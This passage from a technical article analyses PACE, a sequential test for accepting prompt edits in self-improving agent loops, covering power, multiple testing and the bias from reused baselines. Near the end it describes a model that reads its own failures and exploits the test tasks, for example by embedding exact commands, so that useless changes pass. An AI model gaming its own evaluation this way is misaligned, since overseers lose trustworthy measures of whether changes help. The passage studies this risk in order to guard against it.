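|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 50% | 3% | 5% | 30 |
| 3 points | 60% | 18% | 29% | 28 |
| 7.5 points | 75% | 76% | 89% | 20 |

When the true gain is 7.5 points, PACE needs a third fewer tasks on average but has somewhat less power. It saves almost no tasks on a useless candidate, because the rules above allow early acceptance but not early rejection. ZayxShawn reports about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. Accepting one edit early per run could not save that many, so the program probably also stops testing some candidates early.

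More tasks don't always help PACE. Its stake grows in the long run only if more than 63% of the changed pairs are repairs, because a regression shrinks the stake more than a repair grows it. At 60%, the stake shrinks by about 3% per changed pair, and PACE would have at most a 49% chance of accepting the prompt, even with unlimited tasks. A fixed-size test reaches 80% power in the same case with about 1,300 tasks. Betting a fifth of the stake instead of half would suit a 60-to-40 split better, and the stake would take about 150 changed pairs on average to reach 20.

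A strict rule can also do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. On the question-classification task with 16 selection items, Hu and Tang's loops that required a significant McNemar test ended 7 points below those that kept the best score with one model, and 12 points below with another. PACE needs at least eight more repairs than regressions, which rarely happens with 16 items. A team that expects small gains and can easily undo a bad change may be better off keeping the best score, as usual, and running a fresh test at the end.

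### Reusing the same tasks

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If the team tests ten useless prompts with 30 changed pairs each, and the tests are independent, PACE has about a 27% chance of accepting at least one. *SGM* (2025) divides one error budget among all the changes in a run, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a similar scheme. If the team knows it will test ten candidates, it can allow each a tenth of the 5% by accepting a candidate only when its stake reaches 200, which takes 14 repairs in a row.

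The guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate is no more likely to cause a repair than a regression. This is true for a prompt written without knowledge of the test tasks, if those tasks are a random sample and both prompts get new runs. The assumption can fail once the team reuses the tasks.

Reusing stored baseline results saves money but can make useless candidates more likely to be accepted. Suppose the stored run was unlucky and solved only 24 of the 60 uncertain tasks instead of the expected 30. A useless candidate then has 18 expected repairs and 12 expected regressions. Its chance of acceptance rises from 3% to roughly 11%, as it does for every other useless candidate compared with that run. Running the baseline again for each candidate prevents this.

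After an acceptance, the error tends to go the other way. The new prompt probably had a lucky run, so its stored results are too good. If it solved 36 of the 60 uncertain tasks, an equally good successor would show 12 repairs and 18 regressions. PACE would then reject many real improvements. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect in their own loops. When a change was accepted after an earlier acceptance, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for fresh items.

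The more serious failure occurs when whoever writes the prompts has seen the test tasks. A candidate that contains the exact commands for eight failing tasks could produce eight repairs and no regressions. Its stake would reach 25.6, and PACE would accept it, even if it didn't help with any other task. Hu and Tang avoided this by drawing the examples of failures from a separate pool.

ZayxShawn doesn't claim that the theorem covers reuse and treats its effect as an empirical question. The few acceptances in the second experiment suggest that reuse did little harm there, but a more capable model that reads its own failures would have more chances to exploit the tasks. Sengupta likewise leaves open whether such guarantees hold when an agent influences its own evaluation. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee that covers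 a whole run but requires new reference data after every accepted change.
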